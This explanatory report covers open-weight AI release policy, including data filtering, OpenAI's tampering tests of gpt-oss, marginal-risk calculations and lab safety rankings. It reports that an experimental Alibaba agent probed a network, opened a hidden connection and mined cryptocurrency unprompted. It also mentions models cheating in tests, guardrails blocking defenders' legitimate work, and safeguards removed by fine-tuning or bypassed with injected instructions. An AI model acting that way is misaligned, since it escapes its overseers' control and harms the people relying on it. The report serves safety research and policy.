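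The researchers trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. One model learned from all the data and others from filtered versions. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, including many harmless ones.

They then tested the models on biology that is relevant to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. A model could score 46% on the standard multiple-choice test by always choosing the longest of the four answers, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also added a version in which a model could not compare the choices. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, but about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge and common sense.

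To see whether an attacker could restore the missing knowledge, the researchers trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text, in 10,000 steps, each a small adjustment to the weights. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best existing protections, which developers add after the main training. Those protections also wore off when the researchers trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, which did not affect the filtered models. An honest user could therefore remove the added protections by accident.

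Still, 10,000 steps is not very many. The attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, and anyone who can run it for that long can probably run it for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think finding good training material might be harder. The dataset they used, together with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble. They acknowledge that nobody has studied this properly.

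A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. Filtered models did well when they were given a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts the way a model processes a harmful topic, prevented this. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. This may be less serious than it sounds, because someone who has the right text can read it without a model's help.

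It is unclear how well the method would work on the most capable models. The study used small models that had not been trained for conversation, and tested them with exam questions rather than by asking them to plan experiments. Filtering seems better at removing specialised knowledge than general tendencies such as toxic language. Cybersecurity may be especially difficult, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

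OpenAI had less encouraging results with gpt-oss. It roughly halved the text it used from several biology datasets, but gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability trained on the full amount. Halving a dataset is a much weaker measure than removing every suspicious document, so the two results don't contradict each other. They suggest that a developer's claim to have "filtered" its data means little without details.

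### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

Developers of open-weight models had usually tested the version they planned to release by counting how often it refused harmful requests. But a serious attacker would alter the model first. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to find out what such an attacker could make gpt-oss-120b do. OpenAI assumed the attacker had expert skills and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but could not build a similar model from scratch.

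OpenAI first trained a copy of the model to stop refusing. The copy refused almost no unsafe requests and remained just as capable. OpenAI then tried to make the model as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, it trained the model, with access to a web browser, on expert questions and on finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. For cybersecurity, it used 264 hacking puzzles, mostly from student competitions. It compared the results with those of o3, a hosted OpenAI model below the High threshold in both fields, and with those of open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

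| gpt-oss after the extra training | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with o3 | One point better on one of OpenAI's tests and worse on the others; about equal on tests by SecureBio | No better on any test |
| Compared with other open-weight models | Generally the best, often by a small margin; 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek's R1 on SecureBio's tests | Not compared |

The extra training helped much more in biology than in hacking. In simulated attacks on whole computer networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 ever succeeded without hints.

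OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the two questions OpenAI asked before publishing the weights. The first was whether an attacker could bring the model to the High level in biology or cybersecurity. The company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even OpenAI's own training methods had not done so. The second was whether the release would greatly improve the biological abilities of open-weight models. OpenAI decided that it would not, because another open-weight model already scored about as well on most tests. If OpenAI had found that an attacker could reach the High level, its framework would have required strong safeguards against misuse, and most of the safeguards it uses work only on a hosted model.

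Testing gpt-oss after extra training was far better than checking whether the released version behaves safely, but the model passed by a narrow margin. Only weeks earlier, OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. On a new test of practical laboratory problems, gpt-oss clearly beat the other open-weight models even before its extra training. However, OpenAI didn't give those models the same extra training, so it probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added.

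Wallace and colleagues also list reasons why a real attacker might do better than they did. Their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and the hacking practice included no previously unknown flaws in real software. Attackers also have more time, since they can retrain a copy downloaded in 2025 with new methods available in 2027 that OpenAI could not have tested.

### Tampering tests and staged release in 2026

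In a 2026 paper, Casper and colleagues wrote that they knew of no frontier open-weight model other than OpenAI's whose developer had reported such tests before release. Their co-author Zico Kolter chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, but a rival could easily disprove the claim by pointing to its own tests.

There is also no agreed way to do these tests. A safeguard that resists one kind of tampering may fail against another, and a developer could make a weak safeguard look strong by choosing an easy attack. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, suggests that developers say in advance what kind of attacker they have in mind, including the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Outsiders could then at least see whether a company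 had tested its model against a student or a government.

A developer can also stage a release by first offering only a hosted version for outsiders to test. Releasing the weights in stages is harder, as the Stable Diffusion leak showed.

Casper and colleagues describe some technical compromises. A developer could keep part of the model on its own servers so that others can't run it independently, but this makes the model slower, and attackers might reconstruct the missing part. It could tie the model to particular secure chips, which many users don't have. Or it could publish encrypted weights, but current methods handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, and gpt-oss-120b has about 120 billion.

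Companies have been waiting longer between announcing a model and publishing its weights. Meta published Llama 2's weights the day it announced the model, but took 96 days with Llama 3.1. According to RedMonk, the main reason for these delays used to be safety reviews but is increasingly commercial. A commercial delay can still be useful if someone tests the model in the meantime.

Kimi K3 shows how easily companies can waste the chance to have a model tested before its weights are public. Moonshot announced the model in July 2026 and planned to publish the weights at the end of the month. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) planned to run its usual hacking tests only after the weights were public, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Any findings would have come too late to affect the release.

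Researchers are also working on ways to trace models after publication. Some build a hidden mark into the weights, and others compare two sets of weights to tell whether one came from the other. These methods could help the police or a developer identify which model someone had misused, but they wouldn't stop the misuse.

### How to calculate marginal risk

OpenAI's second question about gpt-oss was about marginal risk, which is the idea behind its rule and Google's on rivals' models too. As a formula, it is:

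Added harm = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt a serious cyberattack with the tools they already have. If 1% succeed and each success does $10 million of damage, the expected harm is $100 million a year. If a developer then published a model that raised the success rate to 1.2%, 12 attacks would succeed instead of 10, and the expected harm would rise by $20 million to $120 million a year.

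The answer depends heavily on what would happen without the release. If another developer were going to publish an equally good model in six months anyway, this release would add only six months of harm, or $10 million. If the model helped defenders so much that the success rate fell to 0.9%, its marginal risk would be negative, because publishing it would prevent $10 million of harm a year. So two people who agree about the model itself can disagree about its marginal risk because they make different guesses about rivals and defenders. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes such estimates as complex and dependent on context.

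Small additions accumulate when developers repeat the calculation. With the same numbers, suppose ten developers publish models in turn, each willing to do so if its model adds no more than $25 million a year.

| Release | Yearly harm without it | Yearly harm with it | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $100 million | $120 million | $20 million |
| Second | $120 million | $140 million | $20 million |
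| Fifth | $180 million | $200 million | $20 million |
| Tenth | $280 million | $300 million | $20 million |

Every release passes a test that compares the harm with the new model to the harm without it, even though the releases together triple the harm. Each released model becomes part of the baseline for the next one, so the baseline keeps rising.

One solution is to measure every release against the same starting point. If the developers agreed that annual harm must never rise more than $50 million above the original $100 million, the third release would fail, because it would bring the total to $160 million. Google similarly measures how much a model helps attackers compared with a world without generative AI. Withholding the third model would prevent $20 million of harm a year, though its developer could reasonably complain that it has to stop because of what the first two did.

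In their own work on gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of open-weight releases could gradually reach the High or Critical level without any single release making a big difference. They recommended that developers consider the total risk as well as the risk each release adds. OpenAI did this when it first asked whether gpt-oss reached the High threshold, because that threshold doesn't move when a rival releases a model.

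### How far open-weight models are behind

Defenders can use the time gap between hosted and open-weight models to estimate how long they have before anyone can download an ability that labs now restrict in hosted models. Several groups have measured this gap in 2026, usually by finding the older hosted model that a new open-weight model matches and counting the time between their releases.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* presents the research group's own estimates, which use one index of general ability and another of hacking ability. AISI tested models on hacking tasks and simulated attacks on company networks. Mozilla used data on the length of tasks that models can complete. Sebastian Raschka, an AI engineer, has used a fixed set of benchmarks to track models released up to December, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*.

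| Measured by | Date | What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, in HeadTopics | December 2026 | General ability | Mostly 2 to 6 months |

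The best open-weight model in early December was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. On the day its weights came out, it matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. AISI's figures suggest that open-weight models are also catching up in hacking, where it had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

The gap between open-weight and hosted models is wider for people who can't afford a data centre. On an index where the best open-weight model was only three points behind the leading hosted one, Mozilla found that the best model that fits on a single server was about 10 points behind the top, and the best for a single chip about 23 points behind. A criminal working at home therefore has a considerably weaker model than the three-point gap implies, though a government or a well-funded gang can still run the best open-weight model.

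Open-weight models can already do serious damage. Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, could exploit Firefox security flaws whose fixes the developers had published but not yet sent to users. It produced working attacks on six releases of the browser for about $1,000 each. This is easier than finding a new flaw, because the fixes revealed where the flaws were. But defenders can no longer assume they have weeks to distribute a fix. AISI found that safeguards barely interfered with its tests of two other leading open-weight models.

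If open-weight models stay six or seven months behind hosted models in hacking, then by about April 2027 people will be able to download a model that hacks as well as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical. It could take longer. AISI warns that its results don't show whether open-weight developers can match the unusually large jumps that hosted models made in the spring of 2026.

### The case for publishing weights

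When a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can study the model without asking permission or working to the developer's launch schedule. After DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, independent researchers could do safety research on a model close to the frontier. AISI needs access to weights for some of its work. The Deep Ignorance study would be much less useful if others could not download its models and attack them. Outsiders studying a hosted model usually depend on the developer for access, and the developer can limit what they test.

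Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) reports that Mozilla examined 16 notable releases and found that none included the full information about training data that the Open Source Initiative requires. Without it, outsiders can often see what a model does but can't find out why.

A more everyday benefit is privacy, because a hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patients' records to another company. Researchers in Lausanne have built an open medical model with the Red Cross, following its humanitarian guidelines, and are preparing clinical trials in Switzerland and Tanzania. Released weights can't be recalled, which is worrying when a model is dangerous, but it also means the researchers can be sure that the model they test will still be available afterwards. Users of Fable 5 had no such assurance in June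 2026, when Anthropic had to withdraw it for 19 days.

Open-weight models are also cheaper. One of AISI's simulated network attacks cost about $85 to run with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model performed worse. Competition from open models has probably helped lower prices generally. The price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell from about $20 per million tokens to $0.40 in three years, according to Help Net Security's *Nearly half of open-source AI projects never reach production* (2026). Lower prices matter most to people with little money, and open weights also let them adapt a model to a language that large companies neglect.

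Some defenders need open-weight models because they can't get the help they need from hosted ones. When Hugging Face was dealing with a cyberattack, it tried to use hosted frontier models, but their guardrails blocked the requests, so it used an open-weight GLM model instead. Guardrails that don't distinguish defenders from attackers hinder defenders, and hosted labs don't usually count this harm when they report how many requests their models refuse.

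The broadest argument for open models is that if only a few companies have capable models, they decide who may use them, for what, and at what price, and a government can pressure all of them at once. One alternative is Switzerland's national model, which a public consortium trained on public supercomputers and published with its weights, data and code. In July 2026, after the White House suggested that it might ban American companies from using Chinese models, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter opposing restrictions on open models. By the end of the week, 235 companies had signed it, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI.

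Many of these companies have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that open-weight models run on, and Mozilla's technology chief has described its report as partly advocacy. Openness has also shifted some power to Chinese companies, which make nearly all the best open-weight models. But the argument doesn't depend on its supporters' motives, because a hospital with a copy of a Chinese model can keep using it whatever the Chinese or US government decides.

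### Tying openness to tested risk

Bengio and colleagues accept most of these benefits. They conclude that the benefits may outweigh the extra risk of publishing the weights when a model isn't capable enough to be dangerous. For more capable models, they think developers should run the tests they would run on a hosted model, and then test what an attacker could do after removing the safeguards. The disagreement over open and closed models concerns only a small number of them.

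Özcan and colleagues want to make this a general rule. How openly a developer may share a model would depend on the model's tested risk, and developers would publish the weights of an advanced model only if they had credible evidence that they could manage the dangers. They could still offer models that failed this standard in a more restricted form. Özcan and colleagues object to treating openness as a goal in itself, but they want governments to invest in safeguards that would let developers publish more.

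The proposal depends on tests that may not be good enough. According to Zhang, David Krueger, a machine learning professor in Montreal, told Canadian MPs in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. If regulators demanded proof of safety, nobody could publish a capable model. A workable rule would have to accept weaker evidence, such as a serious but unsuccessful attempt to make the model dangerous. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss are the best example so far.

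Such tests are also expensive, which could favour large companies. A university that publishes a small language model can't spend $1 million attacking it. This is a good reason to require the tests only for models near the frontier, whose developers already spend far more than that on training.

A third objection is that one careful developer achieves little if another publishes a similar model anyway. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that this happens now, because there is no common standard. But a delay still has some value because software companies can use the time to find and fix flaws with the best hosted models. A few extra months would considerably lengthen a gap of only six or seven months.

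Such a rule would not affect most of the 2.5 million public models on Hugging Face. It would affect models like GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, and it is hard to justify publishing their weights before anyone outside the company has tested a deliberately altered copy. Moonshot could have offered Kimi K3 as a hosted model for another month while AISI did its tests. Users who needed their own copy would have had to wait, but if the tests had found something serious, Moonshot could still have kept the weights private.

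## Do owned, independent and open-weight developers differ in measured safety?

In the most detailed comparison available, developers that publish the weights of their best models score about a full letter grade lower on safety than developers that keep them private. Ownership by a large technology company makes much less difference, and whether owned developers score higher or lower depends on which companies count as owned. The comparison covers only nine companies, which also differ in nationality, wealth and how much they disclose.

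### How the AI Safety Index works

The scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute publishes the index about twice a year, and the July 2026 edition still appeared to be the latest in early December.

The institute's staff first collected evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether a company lets outsiders test a model before release and whether it protects whistleblowers. They used public documents, news reports and test results available by 3 June 2026, and sent each company a survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai answered the survey, but Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI did not.

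The indicators fall into six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for keeping control of very powerful AI), governance, and information sharing. Seven outside experts each graded the companies in the areas they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averaged them within each area, and then averaged the six areas.

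| Company | Score | Model examined for safety testing | Weights of that model | Does a large technology company control the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Private | No |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | GPT-5.5 | Private | No, but Microsoft has about a quarter of the shares |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Private | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | Muse Spark | Private | Yes, Meta is one |
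| Z.ai | 0.88 | GLM-5 | Public | No |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | Qwen 3.5 Max | Private | Yes, Alibaba is one |
| xAI | 0.65 | Grok 4.1 | Private | Depends on whether SpaceX counts |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | V4 | Public | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | Mistral Large 3 | Public | No |

Nobody did well. Anthropic's 2.66 is a C+, and no company got more than a D+ for existential safety.

The institute admits that it often can't tell a company with poor safety practices from one that doesn't disclose its good ones. It also has to assume that official reports are truthful. The evidence is old for this field, since it predates GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 and the Hugging Face incident.

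### Comparing the groups

Meta and Alibaba are hard to classify. Both became known for publishing weights, but both kept the weights of the models in the table private and now publish only weaker or older ones. (One of the institute's grading sheets lists Meta's frontier weights as available for private hosting, but this contradicts another sheet and is probably left over from the Llama models.) Classifying the two companies by the model examined makes more sense, but the table below shows the result both ways.

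xAI is a problem for the ownership comparison. It is now part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and by July 2026 it appeared as "SpaceXAI" in a newsletter by Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*. SpaceX is certainly large, though it is a different sort of owner from Google.

| How the companies are divided | Average of the first group | Average of the second group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
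| Hosted and open-weight, with Meta and Alibaba as open-weight | 1.90 | 0.77 | 1.13 |
| Hosted and open-weight, going by the model examined | 1.63 | 0.56 | 1.07 |
| Owned (Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba) and the rest | 1.40 | 1.21 | 0.19 |
| The same, with OpenAI also counted as owned | 1.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| The same, with xAI counted as owned but not OpenAI | 1.21 | 1.32 | −0.11 |

The gap between hosted and open-weight developers hardly changes if Meta and Alibaba are reclassified. Counting OpenAI as owned more than triples the gap between owned developers and the rest, while counting xAI as owned reverses it.

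There are 84 ways to pick three of the nine companies. Only three of these groups have an average as low as the 0.56 of Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral, while 30 have an average at least as high as the 1.40 of Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba. This rough check suggests that chance could easily explain the ownership gap but is a poor explanation for the openness gap.

All three companies with public flagship weights are outside the United States, so nine cases can't separate the effect of publishing weights from that of nationality. The five American companies average 1.78 and the four others 0.64, a slightly larger gap than the one for openness. The gap is larger still between the companies that answered the survey, which average 1.83, and those that didn't, which average 0.58. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, or answering may give reviewers more to give credit for.

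Comparing individual companies weakens the pattern in the averages. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both host their best models, but Anthropic, which no technology company controls, scored 0.65 higher. Google and Alibaba are both large technology companies that kept their flagship weights private, but Google scored more than twice as high. xAI also hosts its models, but it scored lower than Z.ai, which publishes its models.

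Meta is a useful case for studying release policy because its policy changed while its controlling shareholder stayed the same. It rose from sixth place to fourth between the last two editions, after it had stopped publishing its best weights. Hosting may have helped, but Meta also published a more detailed safety framework, and reviewers noticed that it took the risks of advanced AI more seriously after a change of leadership, so it could have improved without the change in release policy.

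### What the lower-ranked companies publish about testing

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got a C+ for risk assessment, despite having very different owners. The companies with lower grades differ widely in how much they tell the public about their testing.

| Company and model | Published tests for dangerous abilities | Outside testing before release |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, Muse Spark | Biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, loss of control | Yes, with several organisations |
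| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, deception | None specified |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | No details | None, according to Z.ai |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3.5 Max | None | None announced |
| DeepSeek, V4 | None | None announced |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | None | None announced |

Meta published a full safety report on Muse Spark. Without safeguards, the model reached Meta's "high risk" level for chemical and biological weapons, because Meta could not rule out that it would substantially help an attacker. Meta released the model after deciding that safeguards reduced the risk to moderate or lower. If Meta had planned to publish the weights, the same result would have been a strong argument against release.

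Meta also finished its outside testing before its own staff used the model widely, whereas OpenAI's outside tests of GPT-5.5 ended only after broad internal use. Reviewers were less impressed with Meta's governance. The company's framework gives its board no power over release decisions, and Meta had enforced an agreement that barred a former employee from criticising it.

Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned no outside testing of GLM-5 before release. The GLM-5 technical report includes a 43.2% score on a test of how well models find flaws in real software, but as evidence of the model's skill rather than as part of a risk assessment.

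DeepSeek has said nothing about safety tests for more than one release. When it published the weights of V3.2 in December 2025, the documentation did not mention any testing for dangerous abilities, according to Shakeel Hashim in Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. Hashim thought V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, but he still called skipping the tests, if DeepSeek did skip them, extremely irresponsible.

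DeepSeek may have run tests without publishing the results. Chinese law requires security assessments of public AI services, so Chinese companies may do more checking than they publish. But no binding national rule in China explicitly covers extreme risks such as help with biological weapons, and nothing suggests that the required assessments include them.

Alibaba has published no safety framework, but reviewers praised its openness about an alarming incident. During training, an experimental agent called ROME probed Alibaba's internal network, opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used the company's chips to mine cryptocurrency, all without being told to. The firewall on Alibaba's cloud service detected the activity, which the research team had not noticed, and the researchers later described the episode in a paper. A small independent lab might not have had such good network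 security, so belonging to a large technology company probably helped in this case.

None of the nine companies had published an independent review of its safety evaluations. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) notes that the White House wants frontier developers to hire outside auditors by the end of December. But Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral did not sign the September accord. If only the signatories comply, the audits will cover only the developers that outsiders already know most about.

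### Mistral's objection

Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight developers. It said its customers decide how to adapt and use its models and can add whatever safety controls they need. It also argued that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is itself a risk. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that his staff had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey without getting an answer, according to eNCA's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*.

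The objection is partly right. One of the 37 indicators measures whether a company stops users from training away a model's safeguards, which is nearly impossible once the weights are public. The safety benchmarks also test the model without the controls a careful customer might add. But the privacy indicator favours open-weight developers, because companies get credit for letting people run a model on their own machines.

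Most of the other indicators have little to do with how a company releases its models. Mistral could test for dangerous abilities, invite outside testers, publish a safety framework and protect whistleblowers without hosting any models. By June, it had published nothing on dangerous-ability tests or outside testing, and it had no safety framework.

The benchmarks and the indicator on removing safeguards both belong to the area called current harms, where Mistral got an F. If the reviewers had given it a B-, the same as Anthropic, Mistral's total score would have risen by at most 0.45, from 0.33 to 0.78, because each area counts for a sixth of the total. It would have moved from ninth place to seventh, still behind Z.ai and Alibaba.

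Other open-weight models did much better on some of the same tests. AIR-Bench measures how often a model refuses requests that break rules drawn from laws and company policies. Z.ai's GLM 5.1 scored 94%, compared with 93% for GPT-5.5, 86% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 40% for Mistral Large 3. Someone determined could still retrain GLM 5.1 to remove these refusals, but its score shows that an open-weight developer can train a model to refuse such requests by default.

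Mistral's point about power is harder to answer with these scores because the index measures how each company handles risk. A company could score very well while contributing to a dangerous concentration of power.

### Are open-weight models easier to attack?

Mistral's claim that customers can add their own controls is partly testable. In *ChannelGuard*, Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026) built a team from several copies of a model. One copy plans the task, others use tools or read stored notes, and another writes the answer. The researchers planted malicious instructions and counted an attack as successful if a harmless marker phrase appeared in the final answer.

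Some instructions appeared directly in the user's request, and others were hidden in tool results or stored notes. The tests covered five models, with 30 questions for each combination of model and attack.

| Model | Filter from the cloud provider | Direct attacks that succeeded | Tool and memory attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (hosted) | Yes, on Microsoft's Azure | 33% | 0 of 90 |
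| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (hosted) | No | Not tested | 0 of 90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (hosted) | No | Not tested | 0 of 90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (open-weight) | No | 77% | 0 of 90 |
| Qwen3-4B (open-weight) | No | 80% | 6 of 90 |

Azure's filter stopped 54 of the 90 tool and memory attacks on GPT-5, and the model resisted the other 36. Llama and the two Claude models resisted all 90 without a filter. Hossain and colleagues concluded that their results don't support a general claim that open models are less safe, and that whether the provider had a filter was the more important difference.

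The tool and memory attacks support the first half of that conclusion, since an old, very small open-weight model did as well as Claude. The second half is less certain. GPT-5 was the only hosted model tested with direct attacks and the only model with a filter. It is also far larger than the two open-weight models, so any of these differences could explain why it did better.

If the filter does explain it, Microsoft made the model safer as the company hosting it and did not need to own OpenAI to do so. A cloud company could put the same kind of filter on an open-weight model it hosts.

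The researchers also tested their own defence, ChannelGuard, which compares text with a list of known attack phrases whenever one part of the system passes it to another. It cut the success rate of direct attacks from 80% to 3% on Qwen and from 77% to 10% on Llama, and neither model got worse at a set of maths problems. This supports Mistral, because it shows that a customer can add a useful safeguard to an open-weight model. But when the researchers reworded the attacks, more than half still succeeded against both models. GPT-5 did no better against reworded attacks, even with Azure's filter. Like other optional filters, ChannelGuard does nothing to stop people who download a model to do harm.

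Results for larger models are similarly mixed. The institute's index includes a test of attacks on AI agents, in which lower scores are better. GPT-5.5 scored 41.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 44.5, while DeepSeek V4 and Mistral Large 3 both scored about 91. But xAI's hosted Grok 4.3 scored 90, and the open-weight GLM 5.1 scored 76.

*New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models were also generally more vulnerable in a newer tracker from the security company Gray Swan. Two hosted models, Grok 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated often in its tests. Whitehead calls the tracker independent, but Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, helped found Gray Swan.

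### Transparency

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), by researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models and other universities, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators covering what each discloses about its data, its models and how people use them. The five open-weight developers outscored the eight developers of hosted models on average, overall and in every area.

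The scores behind that average vary widely. IBM, which publishes the weights of its Granite models, scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and contributes 19 points to the five-company average. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, compared with a mean of 41 for all 13 companies, and Meta was also in the bottom half. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for the lowest score, 14.

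A company's customers may matter more than whether it publishes weights. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses got about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing how they built their models. Businesses often need to know what they are buying, partly for legal reasons, and can switch suppliers if one won't tell them.

The Stanford results don't contradict the Future of Life Institute's, because the two indexes measure different things. A developer can describe a model in detail without testing whether it helps people make weapons, or test thoroughly and publish almost nothing. Publishing weights automatically reveals some facts about a model, such as its size and structure, but doesn't require the developer to run any safety tests.

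Between the 2024 and 2025 editions of Stanford CRFM's Foundation Model Transparency Index, Mistral's score fell 37 points, Meta's 29 and OpenAI's 14, though CRFM had also made several indicators stricter.

### Anthropic, a lab without a controlling technology company

Anthropic came first in the safety index, so a lab can evidently score relatively well without a large technology company controlling it. Google and Amazon hold only minority stakes in Anthropic. In March 2025 the New York Times, citing court filings, reported that Google owned 14% of the company and had no voting rights or board seat.

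Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 under an unusual arrangement, which Fortune described when the company filed its plans in October. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. A company owned by the seven founders has 50.1% of the votes on almost everything else. Ordinary shareholders therefore have almost no control, though they can still sell their shares if Anthropic delays a profitable model.

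The trust is meant to protect Anthropic's safety mission from investors, much as the OpenAI Foundation is meant to do at OpenAI. The trust's powers have no end date, but Anthropic can amend them, and the trust is not publicly known to have stopped a release. Anthropic got a B for governance in the index, the best grade of the nine, but the reviewers gave it before the company published the terms of its listing.

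In April 2026, in its best-known act of restraint, Anthropic gave its new model, Mythos, only to a small group of trusted organisations. Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in nearly every major operating system and web browser, and it could write working attacks without human guidance, in some cases for less than $50.

Later that month, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public. AISI found it about as good at cyberattacks as Mythos, or slightly worse, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI relied on refusal training and vetted access, as it later did with GPT-6 Astra. AISI's experts took six hours to find a way around those safeguards, and it worked on every kind of harmful cyber request they tried. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly check the final version before release.

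Anthropic's choice was more cautious, since it did not depend on safeguards that outsiders had just broken. OpenAI's choice gave ordinary software developers a very useful tool, and its safeguards may well have been good enough by the launch. Ownership doesn't explain why the two labs decided differently, because no technology company controls either of them. Google, which owns its lab, later made a choice much like Anthropic's when it gave Gemini 4 Argon to cyber defenders first.

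The public had to wait until June for Fable 5, a successor with stronger safeguards, which the US government's order soon interrupted.

A dispute with the Pentagon also shows that Anthropic will sometimes give up money. In 2025 it won a defence contract worth up to $200 million. In February 2026 it refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, because it wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it normally uses for foreign companies, and ordered commanders to remove its products within 180 days. Anthropic sued.

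Anthropic's record on military work is still mixed. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute criticised its "questionable military engagements", including a reported link between Claude and a US strike on a girls' school in Iran. The company has neither confirmed nor denied that the military used Claude for that strike.

### Weaker promises to pause

Anthropic used to promise to pause development unilaterally if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from early 2026, replaced that promise with a commitment to consider a pause, depending partly on what its competitors were doing. One reviewer said this retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board".

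Anthropic probably influenced other companies, because it was the first to publish such a policy. But it can't have started the trend, because in April 2025 OpenAI had already reserved the right to lower its requirements in response to a rival. The reviewers also found that Google had effectively cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had weakened its own.

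The companies can defend these conditions in the same way as their rules on rivals' models, because a lab that stops alone may lose customers to a less careful one. But every lab can make this argument, and if each waits for the others, a pause will never begin, even when all of them believe one is necessary.

In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each said they wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already said he would support a pause. All three meant a pause that other well-resourced companies, including those in China, would join at the same time, with some way of checking that everyone had stopped. None of them said what would trigger the pause or who would decide when it could end, and none offered to stop first.
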